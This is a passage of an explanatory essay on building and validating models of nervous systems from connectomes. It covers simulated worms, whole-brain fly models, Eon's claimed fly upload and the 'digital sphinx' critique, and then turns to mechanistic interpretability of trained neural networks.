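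The engineered worms were also not quite normal. They crawled at about 0.02 millimetres per second when free to move, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and their neurons may have behaved differently too. Peptide signalling may be less of a problem in other species, since a peptide can drift across a worm's head much more easily than across a mammal's brain. Even so, the atlas predicted which neurons' activity would rise and fall together in unstimulated worms better than the wiring did.

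### Two simulated worms

OpenWorm, the best-known attempt to build a whole worm in software, began in 2011 as an open collaboration. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes a set of exchangeable modules, including simulated neurons and a soft body moving through fluid. A module called c302 builds the network from the connectome, with neurons as simple or as detailed as the user wants. The builders had recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to infer many of the rest from similar channels in other animals.

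According to Zanichelli and colleagues, OpenWorm can reproduce basic crawling but not learning or navigation by smell or temperature. Its simulated neurons sent signals to the body but received none back. This is a serious omission because the worm may depend on feeling its own body bend. The crab's pacemaker bursts without outside input, but nobody has found a comparable rhythm generator in the worm's connectome. Programmers have often made up input to compensate. *The Virtual Patch Clamp* (2019) describes the stimuli that drove several worm simulators as arbitrary and physiologically unrealistic. A simulated worm's wriggling is poor evidence that the network is right if the programmer chose the input to produce it.

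In 2024 Zhao and colleagues introduced BAAIWorm, a closed-loop simulation of the worm's nervous system, body and surroundings. The simulated surroundings stimulate the neurons, the neurons drive 96 muscles, and the resulting movement changes what the worm senses next. The model worm zigzags towards an attractive target, as real worms do. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, notes that Zhao's team based the connections between neurons on the connectome and the placement of the muscles on anatomy.

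The team had to fit many of the model's parameters. The model has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five of these neurons against direct electrical recordings and set the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They used a computer to adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. They did not strictly require the synapses to match the known neurotransmitters, so a synapse in the model might excite a neuron that the real synapse inhibits.

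The team compared how strongly each pair of neurons was correlated in the model and in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about

√0.076 ≈ 0.28

on a scale from −1 to 1. That is a fair match, but they had tuned the synapses to reproduce recorded activity, and many other settings might have done as well, given the degeneracy found in the crab.

BAAIWorm does not meet the criteria that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a whole-brain emulation. It has 45 per cent of the worm's neurons, half the share they require. It ranks near the top of their scale for the detail of its neurons but near the bottom for neuromodulation because, according to them, no simulation of the worm accounts for neuropeptides. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) similarly treats BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not as a digital twin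 of the nervous system.

Adding the missing neurons would not be enough. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* uses a model with all 302 neurons and 6,702 synapses. Its builders stimulated a few neurons and counted a behaviour as reproduced if most of the neurons associated with it became strongly active. A network could pass that test while sending signals along the wrong paths.

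Realistic crawling is not a demanding test either. Antonio Costa and colleagues built a model with no neurons that matches the speed of real worms and how often they change behaviour. The model generates a sequence of body shapes and then calculates how those shapes would push a worm through its surroundings, according to *A leap in behavioral modelling* from OIST, a research institute in Okinawa. Another team has even attached the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body.

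A better test is to stimulate a model's neurons one at a time and compare the results with Randi's atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, does this for a core group of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* now includes the atlas as primary data for validating the project's models.

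### A plan to stimulate the whole nervous system

The simulated 6502 ran its games because engineers knew how a transistor responds to its inputs. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring the equivalent rule, called an input-output function, for every neuron in the worm. Konrad Kording, who helped run the 6502 experiment, is one of the 37 scientists behind the proposal. An input-output function predicts a neuron's activity from its own state and from the activity of all the cells that affect it, whether through synapses or neuropeptides. The scientists would join these functions in a model and connect the model to a simulated body.

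Haspel and colleagues think OpenWorm fell short because nobody had collected data to simulate a worm. More recordings of undisturbed worms would not be enough, because these recordings show which neurons are active together but not which ones drive the others. In a toy network of 100 neurons, the researchers found that stimulating neurons improved predictions far more than recording for longer did.

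They suggest breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive protein, so that a flash of light would activate about two random neurons per worm. An automated system would paralyse the worms and place them under a microscope ten at a time. The microscope would record every neuron about ten times a second, and coloured markers would identify them. One system could process about 50,000 worms a year.

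Haspel and colleagues count about 90,000 pairs of neurons and estimate that they would need around 900,000 seconds (250 hours) of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. The paper's figure of 250 days is a conversion error. Haspel and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty, and the estimate looks low. Randi and colleagues, stimulating one neuron at a time, recorded for up to 75 hours and covered only two thirds of the pairs in the head. Elsewhere in their paper, Haspel and colleagues expect to need many thousands of hours.

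Measuring how inputs combine would take longer still. Any particular two neurons would both carry the protein in

50,000 × (1/150)² ≈ 2.2

worms per year on average. By chance, about one pair in nine would not occur together in any worm, and most groups of three would never occur. A machine-learning model could fill these gaps if neurons combine their inputs in simple ways, but whether they do is one of the things the project would have to find out.

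The plan also pools data from thousands of worms. Haspel and colleagues would give each simulated worm slightly different input-output functions, drawn from the measured range. As in the crab, though, a circuit with randomly mixed values may not work. Stimulating only two neurons in each worm would reveal little about which values go together. Haspel and colleagues list this among their open questions.

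They would consider the work successful if a thousand simulated worms responded to any stimulation as a thousand real worms would, with the same variety. A single model should produce all the basic movements, feeding, defecation, egg laying and, in males, mating. They leave out learning because it takes longer than the experiments they can run at this scale.

Such a model would contain none of the chemistry inside neurons, so if it worked, it would be strong evidence that copying this worm's short-term behaviour requires no detail finer than whole neurons. It might not work, because some of the worm's neurons handle different signals in different parts of the cell. Researchers could also learn to predict input-output functions from a connectome labelled with the molecules at each synapse. Haspel and colleagues hope to use such predictions in human brains, where neurons have too many inputs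 to test.

Boyden and Kording (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, renewed the call to start with the worm. That year, Zanichelli and colleagues found no public budget for the proposal and no research organisation dedicated to emulating the worm. One of the largest sets of recordings from freely moving worms covered about 150 head neurons in some 60 animals, sampled less than twice a second. Another group had pooled recordings from 284 worms to train neural networks, which could predict the worms' activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to two minutes would require recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

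Each experiment records only some of the worm's neurons, which makes a model of all of them hard to learn directly. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) works around this by treating each neuron's activity as depending only on what the worm is doing. The resulting model can predict movement from neural activity, but because of that assumption it cannot show how one neuron affects another.

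*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes moving OpenWorm's c302 networks to an Intel chip designed to imitate neurons. It still lists incomplete biological data as one of the main barriers to simulating nervous systems.

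## The fruit fly: whole-brain models and virtual bodies

A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, more than 400 times as many as the worm's whole nervous system. Its nerve cord, which does roughly the job of our spinal cord, has another 20,000. The fruit fly is the only animal with legs in which biologists have mapped both, and since 2024 they have used the maps to build computer models that predict what individual neurons do. In 2026 a company attached such a model to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fly's brain.

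### One rule for every neuron

FlyWire, a connectome of one female fly's brain, includes more than 50 million synapses but not the neurons' electrical properties. To turn it into a running model, *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) assumes that all 127,400 neurons follow the same rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge they bring, and sends a spike if its voltage reaches a threshold.

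If v is a neuron's voltage and g is the input currently acting on it, then

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here V₀, the resting voltage, is −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When another neuron sends it a spike, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

w = ± 0.275 × (number of synapses between the two neurons)

in millivolts. The sign is plus if the sender excites other neurons and minus if it inhibits them. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires, returns to −52 and cannot respond to anything for 2.2 milliseconds.

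Solving these equations shows that a spike arriving through one synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron therefore fires only if spikes arrive through about 160 synapses at once, or through fewer synapses in quick succession.

The team took the synapse counts from the connectome, the signs from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter, and almost all the constants from earlier research. They chose only the 0.275 themselves, setting it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube through which a fly feeds.

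Since the team had tuned the model to make MN9 respond to sugar, the response alone proves little. So they shuffled the connection weights at random and reran the simulation. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled weights.

In the model, taste neurons that carry a receptor called Ir94e inhibited MN9, though not enough to stop it responding to strong sugar. This was a surprise, because researchers had thought these neurons helped attract flies to weak salt. Shiu and colleagues then engineered flies whose Ir94e neurons switch on in red light. The light made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but not to one twenty times as strong.

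That prediction depended on the model's assumption that the transmitter glutamate, which can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, always inhibits them. When the team made glutamate excitatory in the model, the Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited feeding.

The team used grooming as an independent test of the model. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there become active. Two groups of these neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to an interneuron called aBN1, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. In the model, only JO-CE strongly activated aBN1, although the direct connections alone would suggest that both groups should. Recordings from living flies showed the same result, probably because JO-F also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1. Silencing those three in the model let JO-F activate aBN1, but the team had not yet tried this in flies.

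### What the 91 per cent measured

Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 per cent agreed with experiments. This often-quoted figure is easy to misread as a measure of how closely the model resembles a fly.

About two thirds of the predictions came from a single experiment. The team bred flies in which light would activate one of 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region, and checked whether each type made the fly lift its proboscis:

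| | Fly lifted its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But most types don't move the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 per cent. The model's main achievement was identifying 10 of the 14 types that do move it. Excluding this experiment, 84 per cent of its predictions were correct.

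Nearly all the predictions were also about the direction of an effect, not its size, such as whether a neuron would respond to sugar or whether silencing it would reduce feeding. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

Some of the model's errors may come from what it leaves out. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but not in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third, which drives MN9. In a living fly, activating Phantom probably releases the third neuron from inhibition. In the model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so the second neuron was not inhibiting the third to begin with. Another neuron, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in flies but not in the model. When the team blocked a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.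 Usnea may therefore depend on neuropeptide signalling, which the worm's wiring diagram also leaves out.

Very different tests may help explain why the fly model succeeded while the worm's wiring predicted its neurons' responses badly. The worm experiments measured how strongly each neuron affected each of the others, throughout the head. The fly experiments mostly tested yes-or-no predictions about two pathways that biologists already knew well and that lead fairly directly from the senses to movement.

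For those pathways, a coarse description of the neurons was enough for coarse predictions. That is some evidence of scale separation in the fly, but extending it to the rest of the brain would be risky. A model whose neurons all follow Shiu's rule could not, for example, include the bursting and rebounding neurons that produce the crab's pyloric rhythm. The connections in Shiu's model also never change, so it cannot learn.

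### Training a model of the fly's visual system

Modellers can look for neuron properties that make the circuit do its job, instead of giving every neuron the same properties. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for the part of the brain that detects motion, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*.

A fly's eye consists of several hundred small units, each with its own lens, and behind each unit lies a column of neurons with almost the same wiring as its neighbours. Lappalainen and colleagues pieced together the wiring of one column and its surroundings, then repeated it 721 times. The resulting model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. Many of the real neurons do not spike, so the model ones have smoothly varying voltages:

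τ dV/dt = −V + V₀ + e + Σ α σ N f(V′)

The sum runs over the neurons that send signals to this one. V′ is the sender's voltage, and f turns it into an output that is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. N is the number of synapses, and σ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition. e is the input from light falling on the eye, and it is zero except in the photoreceptors.

The connectome supplies N, and data on gene activity supply most of the signs. The unknowns are τ (how quickly a neuron reacts), V₀ (its resting voltage) and α (the strength of a single synapse). Neurons of the same type share τ and V₀ (one very large neuron counts as two types), and all connections from one type to another share α. That leaves 65 values of τ, 65 of V₀ and 604 of α, or 734 in total. *How a tiny animal helps us improve brain simulations with AI* (Lappalainen, 2024), a summary for general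 readers, gives the total as 735. Without the connectome, even a model that repeated one circuit across the whole eye would have had about three million unknowns.

The team found the 734 values by training the model to estimate how the image was moving at each point in clips from an animated film, *Sintel*. A second network converted the model's activity into these estimates. It received only one moment's activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from flies.

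Because different values might work equally well, the team trained 50 versions and compared their activity with the results of 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light, and the models, taken together, predicted all 32 correctly. They also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells respond selectively to the direction of motion and that the neurons feeding into them do not.

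The models needed both the wiring and the training. Models with the full wiring but random values for the unknown parameters predicted the light preferences well but not the preferred directions of motion. Models trained on the task also did poorly if their builders knew only which types of neuron connect and left the rest to training.

Even together, the two constraints did not determine a single solution. In real flies, a type of T4 cell called T4c responds to upward motion. It did so in some of the 50 models, but in others it responded to downward motion or had no preferred direction. The average task errors of these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the error was only 0.4 per cent higher when T4c responded to downward motion instead of upward. In those reversed models, two of the neurons that feed into T4c had also swapped their preferences for light and dark.

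The crab's circuit shows the same kind of degeneracy, but here a single extra measurement resolves much of it. Someone who recorded T4c in a living fly could discard the models that got it wrong, and the remaining ones would also be right about the two neurons feeding into it. Lappalainen and colleagues think that sparse wiring helps because it leaves fewer ways to do a task. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, trying to predict each neuron's activity from the task and a map of which neurons connect. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 when a tenth of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when four fifths did.

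This is close to the method Dennett described. The team assumed that natural selection had built the circuit to detect motion and used that purpose to work out details they could not measure. The approach needs a good guess about what a circuit is for, and few parts of any brain have a purpose as well understood as this circuit's. Even the fly's visual system does much more than detect motion.

### Eon's walking fly

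In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly moving around a virtual world and announced that it had uploaded a fly brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one.

Eon published the code for its brain model, but that model was based on one that Shiu and colleagues described in 2024. Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. The new part was the connection between the brain and the body, which Eon did not release with the announcement.

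The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* outlines how Eon combined the brain with part of the fly's visual system and a published model of a fly's body, then used deep reinforcement learning to make the body walk like a fly. In deep reinforcement learning, an artificial neural network learns by trial and error which outputs earn a reward.

A fly's leg motor neurons are in its nerve cord, which FlyWire does not cover. The pattern of muscle commands for each step must therefore have come from something other than FlyWire's wiring. The brain model might still have controlled when the virtual fly walked or which way it turned, but outsiders could not check how much the model contributed.

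Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the visual-system model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might have produced a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed. He accepted that Eon did not have a full copy of a fly, and said he might prefer to call its system a digital twin or an embodied model.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington had been working on a demonstration of this problem since December and rushed to finish it after Eon's announcement. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made a virtual fly walk using a worm's connectome.

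They simulated the worm's 302 neurons with smoothly varying activity. As in Shiu's model, the number of synapses set the strength of each connection, and the sending neuron's transmitter set its sign. The virtual fly had 148 sensors that reported the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles were changing. The team fed these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations, regardless of what each neuron normally detects.

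An artificial neural network called a decoder turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's six legs. Reinforcement learning rewarded the decoder when the joints moved as they do in recordings of real flies. The training did not change the worm's network or the random wiring that fed it.

The body walked with joint angles and leg coordination much like a real fly's. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons altogether. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model reveals nothing about either animal.

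A little trigonometry shows how unrelated wiring can be good enough. Once the legs are stepping, the signals from their joints rise and fall with every step, and the neurons that receive those signals do the same. Suppose the activity of two neurons follows sin(ωt) and sin(ωt + φ). A joint movement with the same rhythm, but any size A and any timing ψ, can then be written as

A sin(ωt + ψ) = c₁ sin(ωt) + c₂ sin(ωt + φ)

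with c₂ = A sin ψ / sin φ and c₁ = A cos ψ − c₂ cos φ. This works unless the two neurons are exactly in step or exactly opposed. A decoder that could only add and subtract might therefore find suitable commands for every joint in almost any network whose neurons follow the rhythm with different delays. The real decoder could do more than add and subtract, though it also had to cope with the physics of the body.

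Realistic walking is therefore weak evidence that a model's brain is a faithful copy, because training can produce realistic walking even with the wrong brain. The main cause of the walking here was a decoder that no fly has.

### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published the preprint with reports from three reviewers, who supported the warning but thought the experiment left too much untested. One noted that Brunton and colleagues had not tested their claim that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, and asked them to replace the connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system.

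They should run that control, but neither result would make lifelike behaviour a good test of fidelity. If a random network also produced walking, the worm's wiring would be irrelevant. If it did not, the worm's wiring must have some useful property, but the walking would still have come from wiring that is not a fly's.

Two reviewers questioned whether the model was as meaningless as its builders said. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and flies may walk with the help of simple circuits that generate rhythms, so the decoder might have found a real rhythm in the worm's network and adapted it to legs. One of them also suspected that the result would be harder to reproduce with less rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight. That seems right, and it limits how far the result applies. A model that passed many different tests of behaviour, including some it was not trained on, would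 be much more convincing than one that only walks.

Brunton and colleagues knew from the start that their model had the wrong brain. The same reviewer asked whether they could have told from the trained model if it meant anything, had they used a fly's connectome and sensible wiring from the senses.

Shiu's 2024 study suggests a partial answer. The team shuffled the connections to see whether the result depended on them. They also silenced or activated single neurons in the model and compared the effects with those in living flies. A model like the sphinx would probably fail the second test even with a fly's connectome, because the decoder can learn to produce the right movement without the right neurons causing it.

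Another reviewer thought the warning should cover every model with many adjustable parameters, however its builders fit them. One example is BAAIWorm, the simulated worm whose builders adjusted its synapses to match recorded activity. The reviewer added that imitating a short stretch of behaviour may be an easy task. Training can still be useful. The visual-system model also relied on it, but its builders judged the result by the activity of individual neurons, which they had not trained it to match.

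### Flies that play video games

In 2026 a project led by the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia published a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the result of a decade-long partnership. The map has 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2026). When the researchers compared the male brain with a female one, they found 7,205 types that were the same in both, 114 that differed, 262 found only in the male and 69 found only in the female. About 94 per cent of the types were therefore the same in both sexes, although males and females behave quite differently. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* concludes that large differences in behaviour can come from surprisingly small changes in wiring.

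If so, a copy of a fly could have nearly all of the wiring right and still behave like a fly of the opposite sex. The overall percentage of correct connections may therefore be a poor predictor of how closely a copy's behavior matches the original's.

Because the map includes the nerve cord, modellers can follow signals from the senses through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles. Within weeks, its best-known use was playing video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly’s Brain* (2026) describes a project by Alex Wormuth, who set out in early September to train the connectome to play Doom. Each frame of the game stimulated sensory neurons, and Wormuth mapped the network's activity to the controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons. Another developer, Jessica Paquette, used the fly's connectome to play Super Mario 64. Her video shows Mario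 jumping and repeatedly bumping into walls.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at how such demonstrations work. In most of those whose code he could find, the connectome does not turn sensory input into suitable actions. The fly that plays Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music, had trained heavily on one song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as Brunton did, or adjusted the connectome's own weights until it played well. Mineault enjoys the projects but says the connectome is "beside the point" in such cases.

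The simulated 6502 also ran video games, but its wiring determined its output, and nobody had to train anything to interpret that output. Flies have no neurons for firing a shotgun, so the people who made these demonstrations had to decide what the neurons' activity would mean.

Wormuth's choice of punishment signal has a better biological basis than the rest. The two dopamine neurons belong to a type called PPL101, which signals unpleasant events in real flies, and another recent connectome shows that pain-sensing neurons in the legs are wired to excite PPL101 neurons. But this signal can train a network only if the network's connections can change in the right way, and a connectome does not include the rules for changing them.

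### The compass, the columns and the local loops

Some parts of the fly's wiring look as if an engineer had designed them. One is the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which activity at one position represents the direction the fly is facing. Mineault explains that the neurons are connected so that the activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. Another is the set of columns behind the eye, which closely resembles a convolutional neural network, an artificial network that applies the same calculation to every part of an image. Lappalainen's team modelled the columns as one of these networks.

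Both structures have understandable functions, and their physical layouts match their tasks. The cortical column, by contrast, has no clear edges and no agreed function. Each of the fly's columns corresponds to a unit of the eye, which may help by giving biologists an independent way to divide the tissue.

Researchers have begun to infer what neurons do from such wiring alone. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, predicted that six types of neuron in the optic lobe help flies see shapes by detecting the angle of lines. These predictions are for other scientists to test.

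The rest of the nervous system looks less like a radio. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) mapped the brain and nerve cord of a single female fly to find out how the brain controls the body. In a conventional view, the brain receives signals from the senses, chooses an action and sends commands to the muscles.

To test it, Bates and colleagues needed an estimate of how strongly each neuron could affect every other. They calculated how a steady signal fed into one neuron would spread. In the calculation, a neuron that gets a fifth of its input synapses from another takes on a fifth of that neuron's activity, and the same rule applies at each connection along every path. They scored about 24 billion pairs this way.

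The team found that the neurons controlling muscles, glands and internal organs are usually influenced most strongly by sensors in the same part of the body. Sensors in the throat, for example, have the strongest influence on the throat's motor neurons, and the movements those neurons cause affect the same sensors. Almost every body part has a similar loop, and neurons that run between the brain and the nerve cord link the loops more weakly to one another.

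One pair of these linking neurons shows how such a loop could work. When a surface looms in front of a flying fly, a neuron called DNp10 makes it extend its legs to land. A second neuron, AN06B002, gets input from sensors in the legs and has connections to DNp10 that should inhibit it. The legs could therefore stop extending as soon as they touch the surface, without the brain having to plan the landing in detail.

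The fly has 1,316 neurons that carry signals down from the brain and 1,849 that carry them up, compared with 1,031 that control muscles, glands and organs. A brain that only sent commands could probably manage with few output fibres. Bates and colleagues sorted the neurons that carry signals up and down into clusters by their connections, and associated many of the clusters with a behaviour, such as walking, grooming, feeding or escape. The compass and the main centre for learning about smells have little direct influence on movement. The team thinks these two regions supervise some behaviours but are not necessary for most.

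Engineers have built robots with control spread out in the same way, so this feature does not make the fly unlike an artifact. Bates and colleagues compare the fly to a robot with a subsumption architecture, in which each module handles one behaviour with its own sensors and motors, and higher modules can take over or suppress lower ones. A fly may therefore have separable parts that correspond to behaviours rather than to stages such as seeing, deciding and moving.

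The evidence for these modules still comes almost entirely from anatomy. Bates and colleagues warn that their scores "do not demonstrate functional connections". The scores do not distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and biologists knew the function of only 9.3 per cent of the linking neurons. For 82 per cent of the synapses, the team had not yet identified both of the connected neurons. The local loops could also be partly a by-product of selection for short wiring.

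At least one prediction from the wiring of these linking neurons has passed an experimental test. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes a study of the synapses that can adjust the brain's commands as they arrive in the male fly's nerve cord. These synapses came from many different neurons rather than a few densely connected hubs, which suggests that the fly can control different movements separately. The map also showed that eight neurons from the nerve cord connect to the giant fibre, a large neuron that triggers escape. Researchers predicted that these eight would affect the escape circuit, and when they activated the eight in living flies, the giant fibre became easier to excite.

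It is less clear how independent the fly's circuits are when the whole brain is active. Studies that count connections have found short paths between almost any two neurons, so a signal might spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* calculates how activity would spread through the wiring and finds many small groups of neurons that barely affect one another, like the well-insulated rooms in Simon's building. The two results are compatible because a path can exist and still carry almost no signal. The calculation also relies on simplified neurons, and confirming it will require stimulating one group in a living fly and recording how much the others respond.

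## Trained neural networks, which nobody designed part by part

Measuring how strongly one group of fly neurons affects another takes a lot of laboratory work. In an artificial neural network, a researcher can change any unit, rerun the program and see the effect on every other unit. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) raised the question of what it would mean to understand such a network if scientists already knew all its connections, its learning rule and everything it had learned from.

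People design only part of an artificial neural network. They write its layout (the units and which ones connect), its objective (the loss, which measures how wrong its output is) and a learning rule that adjusts the connections to reduce the loss. Training then sets the strengths of the connections, called weights, of which a large language model has billions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares trained models to living organisms because in both cases a simple process has produced intricate mechanisms that nobody planned.

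Anyone who has the weights and the code can copy a trained network without understanding it. Engineers specified the arithmetic that each unit performs, so the physics of the chip makes no difference to the output. But the units may not form larger parts with recognisable functions, and if they do, researchers may not be able to find those parts even with complete data.

### A network that adds on a circle

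Nanda, Chan and colleagues did find them in one small network, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to do addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers start again from 0 after 112, much as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network had 512 units in its middle layer and roughly 226,000 weights, and was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums.

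The network soon got all of these sums right and most of the others wrong, which suggests it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights that the trained network treats numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotation. It first turns each input a into two waves, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where

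w = 2πk/113

and k is a whole number that sets the wave's frequency. The middle of the network combines the waves for a and b:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last step gives every possible answer c a score, which is the sum, over several frequencies, of

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The network outputs the answer with the highest score. If c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1, its maximum. If c is wrong, every cosine is below 1, because 113 is prime and so k(a + b − c) can't be a multiple of it.

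A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. In the 100 + 50 example, the correct answer, 37, scores 1 at k = 14, and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. At k = 35, however, 45 scores −0.99. The network relies on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 in total, while the highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, score about 2.6.

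Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Of its 512 units, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing those units' outputs with the formula did not change the network's accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss. Removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of what the network computed mostly made its predictions worse.

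The network therefore has separable parts. Each of the 433 units belongs to a group with one frequency, and the 44 units in the group for k = 14 affect the output only through waves of that frequency. An engineer would instead have written a program that adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Someone who searched the network for an adder like the one in the 6502 would not have found one.

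The circuit formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network still performed poorly on new sums. Its performance jumped later, as the memorised answers faded. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a part of the learning rule that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours solutions with less total weight. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar constraint. The penalty on connections in the artificial retina experiments had a comparable effect.

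### More than one explanation

Other networks have learned the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews follow-up studies in which different training settings led to different circuits, some using many more frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the waves emerge by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features that happen to start with an advantage come to dominate during training. So an explanation of one trained network may not apply in detail to another, just as one crab's conductances may not suit another crab.

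The same network can also have several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. They found different circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and different algorithms that each passed a standard test of causal agreement perfectly. Unlike in the crab, where many sets of parameters fit one recording, the researchers knew every parameter and still could not settle on one explanation.

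Some explanations are still better than others. Nanda and colleagues' account also had to fit the weights, the activity of individual units and the results of altering the network in several ways, and few other accounts would fit all of this evidence. Two correct explanations may also describe the same thing in different terms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that circuits are not the only way to describe a network, and that researchers in the 1990s described some networks as machines that move between a limited number of states.

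### Units that respond to unrelated things

Most units in the addition network deal with one frequency, but a single unit in a large language model typically responds to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has units. A feature might be a particular word, a place or a sentiment.

Three features can share two units, for example, if each feature is an arrow of length 1 and the arrows point 120 degrees apart:

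(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit's activity changes with all three features, so you can't tell from that unit alone which one is present. A later layer can detect each feature by measuring how far the combined activity points along that feature's arrow and ignoring negative results. If only the first feature is present, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer detects only that feature. If the second and third are present together, each measures only 0.5. If all three are present, they cancel out and every measurement is 0.

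Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present at once. It works better in larger networks, because two random arrows in a space of n units typically overlap by about 1/√n, or 1 per cent for 10,000 units. But it makes single units poor parts to study, because one unit's tuning curve would mix several features and lesioning that unit would slightly damage all of them.

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. *ADAG* (2026) cites a finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits made of ordinary units need about as few components as circuits made of features extracted by software. Studying units may therefore be less hopeless than many researchers had assumed, although a small circuit can still be hard to interpret if each component has several meanings.

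### Tracing the steps to an answer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has built tools to separate the features. In *Circuit Tracing*, its researchers train a replacement model that imitates the original but uses features in place of many of its units, with only a few features active at a time. For each prompt, they then graph which features influence which others and remove the weak influences.

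Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. The replacement does not match the original exactly, so they add correction terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, from the original without explaining them. They therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

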